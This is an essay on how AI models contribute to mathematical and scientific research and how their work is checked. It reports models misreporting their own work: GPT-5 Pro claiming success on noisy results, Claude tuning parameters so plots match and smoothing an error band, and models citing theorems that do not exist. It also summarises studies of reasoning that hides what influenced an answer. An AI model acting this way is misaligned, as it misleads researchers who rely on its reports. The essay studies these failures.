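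| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |
| Total | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 | $9,116 |

Seventeen of the 39 answers (44%) passed, meaning they were essentially flawless or needed minor revisions. ProofCouncil submitted only nine answers because of a technical fault. It got one more pass than plain ChatGPT at about 27 times the cost. The UCLA system cost even more and got no more passes than ChatGPT.

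The referees repeatedly found proofs that covered routine steps in great detail but skipped the hard one. In an extreme example, ChatGPT deduced its answer to Problem 4 in a few lines from a theorem almost identical to the one it was supposed to prove. It attributed that theorem to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem. Momus invented a definition for Problem 10 and so worked on an unrelated question.

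ChatGPT's error on Problem 5 was subtler. It cited a result as true everywhere when the result was only true almost everywhere, which allows exceptions. Almost every number between 0 and 1 is irrational, for instance, but 1/2 isn't. The problem was difficult entirely because of the exceptions, and the referees thought a non-expert would struggle to spot the mistake. ChatGPT had presented its proof as complete, while the UCLA system and Momus disclosed gaps in their proofs for the same problem, which at least told the referees where to look.

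Some of the correct proofs had serious citation problems. Problem 2 was a variation on a theorem Richard Schwartz published in 2025 about the shortest possible paper Möbius band. Three systems solved it by adapting Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil followed the original line by line in places, reusing its labels T, B, D and H, but never cited it. The organizers say that a human who submitted this proof would have been flagged for plagiarism, but it passed with minor revisions under the grading rules.

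Other answers impressed the referees. All three called ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5 essentially flawless. The mathematicians who set the problem had needed four to five weeks to solve it, and ProofCouncil found a different proof with a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

The best systems had improved by October 2026. In the third batch, of ten new problems, ProofCouncil solved nine and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Three other systems solved four, three and none. Scores ran from −1 to 1, so an entrant could score higher by submitting nothing than by submitting a bad proof. One system, Siege, declined five of the ten problems and scored zero on each of those.

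### Authors and outside experts

*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) cites American Mathematical Society guidelines that place primary responsibility for correctness on the author. Authors still miss errors. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) collected 100 online mathematics papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors had later disclosed mistakes, 109 in all. One author thanked a reader for pointing out a miscalculation. Another withdrew a lemma that the main result depended on and wrote, "we do not know whether it is true." Because the team looked only for papers with known errors, the collection can't show how common errors are.

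Outside experts catch more errors, but there aren't many of them and their reviews take time. First Proof needed 30 experts to review 39 short proofs. One referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to rewrite a single ProofCouncil answer. The experts also have to come from the right field, as the Problem 5 error shows, and even then they may disagree. On Problem 8, ProofCouncil relied on a supposedly known fact that isn't in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof. They debated whether the answer deserved rejection or major revisions, and the organizers rejected it.

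OpenAI had to withdraw one claimed solution in the February round of First Proof, and wrote in its account of the round that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review".

### A second model

When experts are scarce, the obvious substitute is to have a second model check the work. Barkallah and colleagues tested this on 16 proofs from First Proof's second batch. Thirteen were flawed and three were correct, and the referees had identified 24 errors in total. When asked simply to read each proof and list its errors, GPT-5.5 found 54% of those the referees had identified. About a quarter of the errors it listed didn't match any the referees had found.

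The team did better by having the model rewrite each proof as a set of self-contained blocks. Each block states what it assumes, what it concludes and why, and the model checks it separately. This makes it easier to notice when a later step relies on a stronger claim than the one proved. For example, one step in an olympiad proof established that a set couldn't contain both a number and its negative, but a later step assumed that all the numbers in the set had the same sign. A single run found 66% of the errors the referees had found, and repeated runs raised this to 71%.

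These results may slightly overstate the model's ability, because the team kept only proofs on which all the referees agreed, which left out borderline cases. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, did worse on the 100 papers with known errors, missing about 40% of them even after eight runs. Newer models will probably do better on both tests.

A model can be better at finding proofs than at checking them. Barkallah and colleagues note that Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but was only 50% accurate when it graded Olympiad proofs.

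Models can also check their instructions. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* is the log of a Claude agent that started its research from a written brief. After fifty minutes, before computing anything, the agent argued that the quantity in the brief was identically zero wherever it could be calculated, so there was "nothing to fit". Much later it sensibly reviewed this argument as a referee would, noting that "maximal suspicion is warranted", though it was still checking its own work.

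### Why three checkers may be little better than one

Using several checkers can compensate for the unreliability of each one, but it helps less when they miss the same errors.

Suppose there are 1,000 errors and each of three checkers misses 20% of them. If the misses are independent, 200 errors remain after the first check, 40 after the second, and 8 (0.8%) after the third.

Now suppose none of the three checkers can detect 100 of the 1,000 errors. Each checker still misses 200 errors in total, so it misses 100 of the other 900, or one in nine. The first checker leaves 100 of those 900, the second about 11 and the third about one. Together with the 100 that none can detect, about 101 errors escape, or 10%. Testing the checkers one at a time would give the same 20% miss rate in both cases, and a hundred more checkers with the same blind spot would still miss those 100 errors.

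The GPT-5.5 test resembles the second case. One plain reading missed 46% of the errors. Two independent readings would together have missed only 21%, but repeated readings found almost no new errors.

The First Proof answers show a similar pattern. On Problem 3, ChatGPT and the UCLA system, which also ran on GPT-5.5 Pro, relied on two very similar lemmas and attributed both to papers that don't appear to contain them. A reader who compared the two answers might have found the agreement reassuring.

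Separate panels of models can also miss the same errors. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 Olympiad, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. On Problems 3 and 6, the panel of models that selected the system's answers and a separate model jury both credited proofs that the official graders gave one point out of seven each. The search process makes this kind of mistake more likely, because a system that keeps writing proofs until one passes will sometimes stop at a wrong proof whose error the checker can't detect.

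A useful extra checker therefore has different weaknesses from the others, but it doesn't need to be more accurate. In the illustration, a person who catches half of the 100 invisible errors helps more than any number of additional models that catch none.

### What Lean can settle

If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and any other assumptions the file declares. Verbeken and colleagues mention that people have found bugs in the kernels of proof assistants, but this is a small worry compared with a model that misses 46% of errors.

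A file can also contain "sorry", a placeholder that lets Lean accept a step without a proof. Readers should therefore check that the final version has no "sorry" left in it, and check which assumptions the proof uses.

Formalization can also catch errors in human work. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes the formalization of a published theorem behind a landmark result in quantum computing. The printed theorem requires a number k to be at least m times d, but a later step in the proof needs k to be at least 400 times m times d. With m = 2 and d = 3, the printed condition allows k = 6, while the proof needs k to be at least 2,400. The error was typographical, and the conclusion still holds under the stricter condition.

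Until recently, people could seldom use Lean on research mathematics because it lacked many of the necessary definitions and earlier results. In a Nature feature on the first half of 2026, Thang Luong of Google DeepMind said there was "only a handful of problems you can formalize". That soon changed. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) reports that the July proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about networks, came with a formalization of both the proof and the earlier work it relied on. In August OpenAI released results on ten open problems, and Liu notes that all ten had Lean certificates. By September, according to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Claude had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, in more than 13 million lines.

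An agent that works in Lean from the start also spares people most of the sorting that Aletheia's answers required, because Lean rejects invalid proofs before anyone has to read them. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind agent of this kind solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it attempted, at a few hundred dollars per problem.

### Is it the right statement?

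Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. Lean's conventions can mislead even a careful reader. Its natural numbers start at 0, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. In ordinary arithmetic, a − b = 0 only when a = b, but in Lean's natural numbers it is also 0 when a = 2 and b = 3. If the formal statement of a famous conjecture contained an error like this, a model could "disprove" the conjecture in one line, and Lean would accept the disproof.

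This problem arose in practice in the Erdős project. Fifty of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers addressed the wrong question, and Lean would have accepted a formal proof of any of those 50. For problem 75, someone had to know what Erdős had been trying to ask, because comparing the formal statement with Bloom's website, or even with Erdős's paper, would not have been enough.

To check this, a reader needs only the final statement and the definitions it uses, which are usually a small part of the file, rather than millions of lines of proof. But the reader has to know the subject and, preferably, should not have written the statement or definitions. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) describes a process in which copies of GPT-5 write and check a proof before it goes to Lean. If a model that has misunderstood the problem also writes the formal statement,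 the same misunderstanding can end up in both the proof and the statement, and Lean will accept the proof.

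## Do records from the natural sciences show the same pattern?

Published records from physics and biology only partly show the same pattern. People choose the questions and models often supply a useful idea, much as in mathematics. Checking differs because no tool like Lean can confirm a claim about immune cells or fusion fuel. Scientists instead compare the claim with a simulation, an experiment or an established theory, and a wrong answer can agree with any of these for a while.

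The records are also less complete. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), a collection of case studies for OpenAI, links to complete chats for its three physics cases, on black holes, cosmic strings and fusion. For its immunology case it prints only prompts and excerpts, and twice marks an output as "not shown". *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) is a similar collection for Google, mostly in computer science. Its physics case gives only a summary of an automated search and one quoted instruction. *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), a Harvard physicist's account of two weeks supervising Claude, quotes some exchanges and links to the plan and samples of the model's notes, but doesn't include the whole conversation. Outside the three linked chats, readers see only what the authors chose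 to show, which is weaker evidence, especially about failures.

### Physics that works like mathematics

Cosmic strings are hypothetical, extremely thin defects that may have formed in the early universe. A loop of string would give off gravitational waves at a series of frequencies called harmonics. Robert Scherrer of Vanderbilt University wanted a formula for the power in the nth harmonic, which depends on a difficult integral over all directions. After about six months, Scherrer had solved it only for square loops and even n. For large n, the integral is approximately

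4π(ln n + ln π + γ)

where γ is about 0.577. In *Gravitational Radiation Power Spectrum of Garfinkle-Vachaspati Cosmic String Loops* (2024), Scherrer and the graduate student David Storm had reported numerical results suggesting that the formula also held for odd n, but their derivation didn't work there.

Scherrer asked GPT-5 Pro for the odd case. The first attempt ran for hours without an answer, so Scherrer stopped it and tried again, this time mentioning the earlier paper. After 40 minutes, the model derived the same formula by a different method, along with a small correction. The correction lowers the estimate by about 4% at n = 1 and hardly changes it at n = 10. The model also compared its formula with numerical values of the integral.

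The derivation was new to Scherrer, but the answer was the one he expected, and the prompt pointed to a paper that contained it. This made the result easier to check and the problem easier to solve.

Google's team then worked on loops of any shape. Its program had Gemini propose a formula and write code to evaluate it, compared the result with a precise numerical value, and sent any error message back to Gemini. The program explored about 600 branches and abandoned more than 80% of them early. Three of the methods it found were mathematically correct but useless in practice, because they add and subtract enormous numbers. For the 20th harmonic, terms as large as 10²⁶ have to cancel to leave a number near 1, but ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits.

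Each time Gemini found a working method, the team told it not to use that method again, and it found six methods this way. A larger version of Gemini then found an algebraic slip in the fifth, which the numerical screening had apparently missed, and simplified the sixth. Woodruff and colleagues call the result a closed form, though the power is still an infinite sum. *Solving an Open Problem in Theoretical Physics using AI-Assisted Discovery* (2026) develops the result further.

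People chose the integral, supplied the numerical standard and ruled out repeated methods. In between, the program made most of the decisions about what to try next. It could do so because it had a numerical target, which few scientific questions provide.

A calculation about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, had an even better check. *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) reports that early versions of ChatGPT had not impressed Andrew Strominger, one of the physicists. According to Anthropic (2026), the physicists worked out the cases with few gluons by hand. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified their expressions, noticed a pattern and conjectured a formula for any number of gluons. Another version of GPT-5.2 independently derived the formula and proved it in about 12 hours. The formula also passed two standard analytic tests. As in Aaronson's quantum proof, people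 set the problem and the model found the expression they were missing.

### When the person already knows the answer

Alex Lupsasca, of Vanderbilt and OpenAI, asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation describing fields around a rotating black hole. After five minutes, the model answered that there were none beyond trivial ones. Lupsasca had recently found three, and so knew this was wrong. In a new chat, Lupsasca first asked about the same equation in empty space, which the model solved in about ten minutes. Lupsasca then repeated the original question, and the model found the right symmetries in 18 minutes.

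A physicist who didn't know the answer could easily have accepted the first reply. The choice of warm-up was also a substantial hint, since the two equations have the same symmetry structure. But one attempt of each kind is too few to tell how much the hint helped.

Brian Spears of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had a less certain target. In one approach to fusion, a hot spot ignites and a burn wave spreads into cold, dense fuel. Spears wanted to know how the density should rise between the hot spot and the dense fuel for the wave to travel fastest. GPT-5 Pro quickly wrote a simplified model and code to solve it. It was much worse at finding conditions under which anything interesting happened, and Spears spent several hours adjusting them. GPT-5 Pro kept reporting success when its results were noise. Spears also warns that it "silently swaps out detailed numerical solves" for approximations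 that follow the trend the user wants.

One such substitution may remain uncorrected. Fusion produces alpha particles, which travel some distance before they heat the surrounding fuel. Spears's account includes this effect and relies on it to explain the best density profile. The printed code, described as the complete code for the main result, defines the distance but never uses it, so all the alpha energy is deposited where the particles form. Either different code produced the result, or the simulation lacks an effect that the explanation depends on.

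Spears had asked for that explanation partly to avoid being fooled, and it matched the simulation fairly well. But the same model wrote both the simulation and the explanation, and it already had the result when it wrote the explanation, so their agreement is weak evidence. Spears also overstates the time saved, estimating that the work shrank from six person-months to six hours, a factor of about 1,000. At 160 working hours a month, six person-months is 960 hours, so the factor is 160.

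### A question about immune cells

Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, had an old result that the lab couldn't fully explain. The lab had activated human T cells, a type of immune cell, in the presence of 2-DG, a molecule that resembles glucose. It then washed out the 2-DG and grew the cells for two weeks, and many more of them than usual became Th17 cells, which promote inflammation.

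2-DG stops cells from using glucose for energy, but it also interferes with the sugar chains that cells attach to many proteins. Unutmaz uploaded a figure of the data and asked GPT-5 Pro for possible mechanisms. The model pointed out that giving the cells less glucose had a weaker effect than 2-DG, so a lack of energy probably didn't fully explain 2-DG's effect. It proposed that damaged sugar chains weaken the cells' response to IL-2, a signal that normally holds back Th17 development. Unutmaz writes that this idea hadn't occurred to the lab.

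To separate the two effects of 2-DG, the model suggested adding mannose, a sugar that restores the sugar chains without restoring glucose use. The lab had already done this and found that mannose almost eliminated the increase in Th17 cells. This result supports the explanation based on sugar chains. It is weaker evidence of the model's foresight because, as Unutmaz acknowledges, the model may have known about the experiment from the lab's preprint. The result also can't show that IL-2 is responsible, since 2-DG affects the sugar chains on many proteins. The model also suggested experiments on IL-2, but the lab had not done them.

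The model's other prediction is less likely to have come from memory. Unutmaz asked how brief exposure to 2-DG would affect T cells engineered to attack lymphoma. The model predicted that they would kill more cancer cells over three days, and the lab's unpublished experiment showed that they did. But a guess of "more" or "less" is right about half the time, and Unutmaz doesn't report the measurements.

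The printed excerpts contain no human corrections, but without the full chat nobody can tell whether there were any. In the summary, Unutmaz credits the model with predicting that memory T cells, which have encountered an infection before, carry the effect, but in the model's first answer this is only one possibility among several. It becomes a firm claim only in a later reply, which cites the lab's own results for separated cell types.

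### From a chat to the laboratory

Most of the T cell experiments came before the conversation, whereas the Virtual Lab, a system from Stanford and the research institute Biohub, held its discussions before the experiments. Biohub's *AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job done quickly* explains that a person poses a question and creates an AI "principal investigator", which recruits a team of specialist agents and holds meetings with them.

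The task was to design proteins that bind to newer variants of the COVID-19 virus. The agents decided to modify nanobodies, which are smaller than ordinary antibodies and easier to design on a computer, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery*. This was an important steering decision. The agents started from four known nanobodies, chose programs to score mutations and predict how the proteins would fit together, and produced 92 designs. The AI part took only a few days (Stanford Report, 2025).

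Biohub's scientists then tested the designs. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* highlights two successes, each a nanobody with four mutations. One gained the ability to bind to the variants JN.1 and KP.3, and the other gained the ability to bind to JN.1. The commentary describes the system as autonomously generating and validating "functional therapeutic molecules". That is an overstatement, because people ran the experiments, and a protein that binds to a virus in a laboratory would need much more testing before it could be used as a treatment.

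In a public review of the preprint *The Virtual Lab*, the reviewer reported that the agents wrote 99% of the words but that it was unclear how many were useful. As with Salim's chat, the word count is a poor measure of who contributed what. A person also had to fix errors in file handling and in running the tools. The reviewer noted that nobody had compared the team of agents with a single chatbot, so the team's success doesn't show that the meetings helped.

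### What changes without a proof

A mathematician can sometimes refute a model's claim with one counterexample before typing the next message. In Unutmaz's experiment, just growing the cells took two weeks. An error in a proposed mechanism can therefore go uncorrected for the whole conversation, and the model can base several more suggestions on it.

The data may be wrong too. CD161, one of the markers in the T-cell figure, also appears on another type of immune cell, so some of the cells might not have been Th17 cells. GPT-5 Pro suggested a test to rule this out. Without such a test, a model can analyse the figure correctly and still explain an effect that didn't occur.

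Unlike a valid proof, which settles its theorem, even an experiment with good data usually rules out some explanations and leaves others. The nanobody tests showed that two designs bind, but they can't confirm the agents' reasons for choosing them. Stronger models have since replaced all the ones in these records and probably make fewer mistakes, but researchers still have to wait two weeks for the cells to grow.

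### An error caught late

Schwartz deliberately chose a problem he was confident he could solve without AI. It concerned the C-parameter, which describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. At C = 3/4, the usual approximation predicts a spike that isn't physically real. Schwartz wanted a better calculation that removed the spike.

None of the leading models could do this from a single prompt, so Schwartz supervised Claude Opus 4.5 using only text instructions, without editing files or pasting in his own calculations. Claude, GPT and Gemini helped write a plan with 102 tasks, and after three days Claude had a 20-page draft with curves that agreed with the simulations.

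Schwartz then read the draft closely and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match. When he later asked for an error band, Claude left out one source of uncertainty because it made the band too wide, and smoothed the curve to make it look better.

The most serious error was in the factorization formula, which splits the calculation into parts that physicists can work out separately. The rest of the paper depended on this formula. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz missed the error at first. He spent hours establishing that the formula was the problem, then told Claude in two sentences that its treatment of particles flying close together was wrong and that it had to derive a new function for them from first principles. Claude did so and repaired the calculation.

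Schwartz also had to tell Claude which standard tests to run, though Claude needed only about five minutes for each. GPT and Gemini checked the detailed calculations, but Schwartz still found a few places where all three models had missed the same terms. Claude did nearly all the calculating across more than 110 drafts. The most valuable human contribution was a short objection, and a transcript would hardly show the hours of work it took to reach.

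*Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026) presents the finished formula and a smooth curve without the spike. Schwartz notes that the final plot looks much like the earlier, faked one. A reader who judged the plots by appearance would have accepted both. A comparison with real collision data was left for a follow-up project.

### An error that reached print

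GPT-5 proposed a new line of research while the physicist Steve Hsu was testing it on one of his own papers. In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Hsu describes using separate copies of models to generate and verify each step, with help from Gemini and Qwen-Max. *Physics Letters B* published the resulting paper after peer review.

The paper is about nonlinear versions of quantum mechanics, in which the law governing a system depends on its state. Relativity requires that the order of two events doesn't matter if they are too far apart for light to travel between them in time. GPT-5 suggested checking whether a theory gives the same result regardless of which event's location its equations update first.

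Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, showed that this test measures the wrong property. A theory is local if its energy is a sum of contributions that each depend on a single place. The test gives these results:

| Type of theory | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Passes | Passes |
| Nonlocal | Fails | Fails |

The test distinguishes local theories from nonlocal ones without checking whether they are linear. But Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski showed 35 years ago that a local nonlinear theory can conflict with relativity. Suppose Alice and Bob share two entangled particles whose spins are always opposite. The average spin of Bob's particle is zero, so a force proportional to that average is also zero. If Alice measures her particle and finds its spin pointing up, the spin of Bob's particle now points down, its average becomes −1,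 and the force on it switches on instantly, however far away Bob is. GPT-5's test doesn't account for entanglement, so it doesn't detect this conflict.

The original question may still have been a good one. Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, calls it valid and unsolved, because nobody had shown in print that a recent nonlinear theory breaks causality. GPT-5's test rules out that theory. Oppenheim agrees that the theory fails, but he attributes the failure to entanglement, so the test gives the right result here for the wrong reason.

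The verifying models, Hsu and the journal's referees all missed the error. Even Oppenheim noticed it only "after a while", according to *Theoretical Physics Slop*. When he asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the paper, none found the flaw until he pointed them towards it.

Models can find serious errors in papers, however. Woodruff and colleagues had a Gemini model review a cryptography preprint, then criticize and revise its own review twice. It found that a definition required two digests to match for every choice of random numbers, but the construction guaranteed a match only for almost every choice. Outside experts confirmed that the flaw was fatal. The more demanding prompt may have helped, but this flaw was also easier to find than the one in Hsu's paper, because the preprint contained both the definition and the construction that failed to meet it. To find Hsu's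 error, a reviewer had to ask whether the equations tested the right thing. A formal check in Lean couldn't have settled that question either, although superposer, in *We are in the era of Science Slop*, suggests that the promise of such checks is partly why mathematicians have been ahead of physicists in adopting AI.

### What 253 submissions declared

The Agents4Science conference, held online on 22 October 2025, required an AI system to be the main author of every paper. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) analyses the 253 complete submissions, of which the conference accepted 48. Roughly 64% of the submissions were about AI itself and only ten were in physics, so the submissions are a limited guide to the natural sciences.

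Authors declared how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages: forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiment, analysing the results, and writing. For each stage, they chose at most 5%, 5–50%, 50–95%, or at least 95%.

| Declared AI share | All submissions | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% at every stage | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| More than half at every stage | 56.7% | 55.3% |

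People were more involved in forming hypotheses and designing experiments, and left more of the analysis and writing to AI. This fits the cases above, where people chose the questions.

Bianchi and colleagues also conclude that accepted papers had more human guidance, but the evidence is weak. The percentages imply that about 7 of the 59 submissions in the top row (12%) were accepted, compared with 19% of all submissions. With so few papers, that difference could easily be chance, and the second row hardly differs.

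Three models reviewed every submission on a scale from 1 to 6, and human experts saw only the 79 with the best average scores. GPT-5's average score was 2.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 4.2. On the papers that experts also reviewed, GPT-5's scores differed from theirs by 0.91 points on average and Gemini's by 2.73. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had selected only the positive results.

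The models were better at finding contradictions within a paper. One found that a statistic was 0.0148 in the text but 0.005 in a table. All three found that another paper named different genes as its main result in different places. An automated search also flagged at least one possibly invented reference in 142 of the 253 submissions. The organizers published the papers, reviews and checklists, but the AI shares are the authors' own estimates, and readers can't verify a declared share of 95% from a checklist.

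## What do published transcripts leave out?

Published transcripts leave out the conversations that people give up on, and nobody counts these, whereas the Agents4Science organizers could count the papers they rejected. Even the transcript of a successful chat omits what the person worked out beforehand and much of what the model did without showing it. Some of these gaps exaggerate the human's role, and others exaggerate the model's.

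### Failed sessions

Suppose mathematicians make 200 attempts at open problems. In 180 of them an expert steers the model closely, and in the other 20 someone pastes in the problem and waits. Both approaches work 5% of the time, which gives nine steered successes and one unsteered success. If only the successes are published, the apparent success rate is 100%. If five of the 190 failures are published too, the apparent rate is still 10 out of 15, or 67%.

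In this example, expert steering makes no difference to whether the model succeeds. An expert steered nine of the ten successes because an expert steered nine in ten of all attempts. A reader who can't see the failures has no way to discover this, and may also conclude that steering makes the model succeed.

*FrontierMath Erdős* calls announced AI solutions "a numerator without a denominator", because the announcements leave out how many problems the AI tried. Tom Adamczewski, of the research organization Epoch AI, and Thomas Bloom took 68 conjectures from Bloom's Erdős problems website that were open in August 2026. They gave five models one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none. Astra also disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931, but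 the disproof cost $405, which was over the budget, so Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it.

Astra then got many more attempts, often with larger budgets, which raised its total to five solved conjectures. It succeeded in 14 of its 20 attempts on those five (70%), but all 172 attempts on 56 others failed, so its overall success rate was about 7%. The 14 successful attempts cost less than $5,000, while the whole effort cost over $220,000. Publishing only the successful logs would therefore leave out about 98% of the spending.

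Companies often publish their successes without saying how many problems they tried. The unit distance proof came from a test on what OpenAI called "a collection of Erdős problems", and the proofs in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) were "a selection". OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) took this as the cost of each solution and pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

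OpenAI's next release was better in this respect. In October it published 722 papers in 372 groups and said that it had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). That suggests a success rate of about 9%, though a group may not correspond to exactly one problem. The count of successes was also provisional, since OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

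A few people do record failures. Tao (2026) praised a project by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven that logs both good and bad outcomes on open problems. In January 2026, it showed a success rate of only one or two percent on the Erdős problems. Newer models do much better, but Tao's explanation for why failures are underreported still holds: people have little incentive to report that a model made no progress, and such reports rarely go viral.

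Selection can also create a false link between difficulty and human help. Tao noticed in early 2026 that the more AI had contributed to a solution, the simpler the solution tended to be. According to The Decoder, he thought this was partly a selection effect. Running a model unattended on hundreds of obscure problems takes little effort, so most unattended successes are on those problems, while experts save their time for harder ones. The published records would show this pattern even if the experts' help made no difference. The later unit distance proof did not fit the pattern, since a model solved a famous problem in one go.

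### Thinking away from the keyboard

Aaronson got the crucial function from the model in half an hour, but he and Witteveen spent about a week on the proof. A reader who counts moves in the chat will miss nearly all of that week's work. The gap between what the chat shows and the work behind it is even wider for Schwartz's correction, which is two sentences long but took hours to work out.

Finding the right question before the conversation starts can be most of the work. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas" is often much more difficult than proving them. If Litt spent a month finding such a statement and a model then proved it, the transcript would contain one sentence from Litt and several pages from the model. Any of the methods for dividing up a transcript would credit the model with more of the work than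 Litt.

Even a run with no human messages can depend on a lot of human thought. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures from 652 open problems. Where Erdős had left a question vague, Bloom picked the version that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest one. Contributors to a Google DeepMind library had already written 50 of the conjectures in Lean, and an automated system translated the other 18, which Bloom then checked. An agent's log would start with the finished Lean statement and omit this work, which readers know about only because Adamczewski and Bloom described it in their paper.

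Transcripts can also leave out contributors other than the person who typed the prompts. A log of Alpöge's work on the Jacobian conjecture would include Akhil Mathew, who led him to the question, only if Alpöge happened to mention him.

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay based on a lecture to that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, suggests that authors describe their insights and false starts to help others absorb a proof. Such an account can fill some of the gaps in a transcript, but it has the weaknesses of any report from memory. It is also easy to abuse, because anyone can say afterwards that they had the idea before the model wrote it down, and the transcript can't disprove that claim.

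### Hidden model work

Published transcripts can also leave out part of the model's contribution. For example, a model might consider two methods in its hidden reasoning and present only the first. If the user then suggests the second and it works, a reader of the transcript would credit the user with the idea, although the model had thought of it too.

OpenAI's August release shows how little of the reasoning readers may get. For each proof, OpenAI published a model's narration of its thinking. Willison explains that a model reconstructed this narration from reasoning traces that OpenAI did not publish. A narration can put the steps in a neater order and leave out whatever seemed unimportant. In October, OpenAI provided summaries of the reasoning for only 10 results, according to TechSpot.

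The finished proof is a poor substitute for what a transcript leaves out. Tao argues that people writing up a proof leave signs of what they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. AI-polished text can make the routine and difficult steps look equally easy, so a reader who has only the final text can't tell whether the model found the key step on its first attempt or after many.

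Leaving out discarded attempts usually makes the model look more reliable than it is. If a program runs ten copies of a model and shows only the best answer, the user sees one correct proof and doesn't know that nine others failed. Information can also pass between parallel conversations with no record of the transfer in either transcript, as Mizuno warned about ChatGPT's memory.

Instructions from the surrounding software can affect the work too. In the tests on the 68 conjectures, a tool showed Astra how much of its budget was left, but calculated the figure from a cheaper model's prices. When Astra had spent $300, the tool showed about $160 spent and $140 remaining. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that Astra might have behaved differently with the correct figure. A reader of the log who didn't know about the mistake could easily misunderstand why Astra kept exploring or changed its approach.

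Willison welcomed the transparency of the August release but complained that it didn't include the prompts. He had just seen a prompt from Anthropic's use of Claude to look for weaknesses in cryptography, in which Anthropic reminded the model that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". This is steering, even though it contains no cryptography, because a person is deciding what kind of discovery is worth pursuing. If the prompt had been left out, it would look as if Claude had chosen to pursue the harder problems by itself.

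### Does the written reasoning explain the answer?

Publishing the full chain of thought would solve only part of this problem, because the text may not describe what led to the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it does.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* is the best-known test of whether a model's chain of thought discloses what influenced its answer. The researchers took multiple-choice questions from two standard tests and added six kinds of hints, including an answer suggested by the user and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. Explanations that left out the hint were also longer than those that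 mentioned it, so a long, detailed chain of thought isn't necessarily honest. In another experiment, models rewarded during training for exploiting hints mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Those models are now old, and planted hints are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without such hints. One sign was a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifying it differently each time. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then yes again when the rivers are swapped. Models trained to reason at length did better but still weren't entirely faithful.

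In early 2026, Young repeated the hint test on 12 models that anyone can download. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted faithfulness better than its size did. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, models acknowledged its influence 53.9% of the time. Three scoring methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the exact percentages depend on the method used.

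Young's paper also reports a keyword search that is more relevant to research transcripts. It found acknowledgments of the hints in about 87.5% of the hidden reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models notice the influence and leave it out of their answers. The search is crude evidence for that, because a model can mention a hint without acknowledging that it relied on the hint. Still, most shared chats contain only the answers, so their readers would miss many of these mentions.

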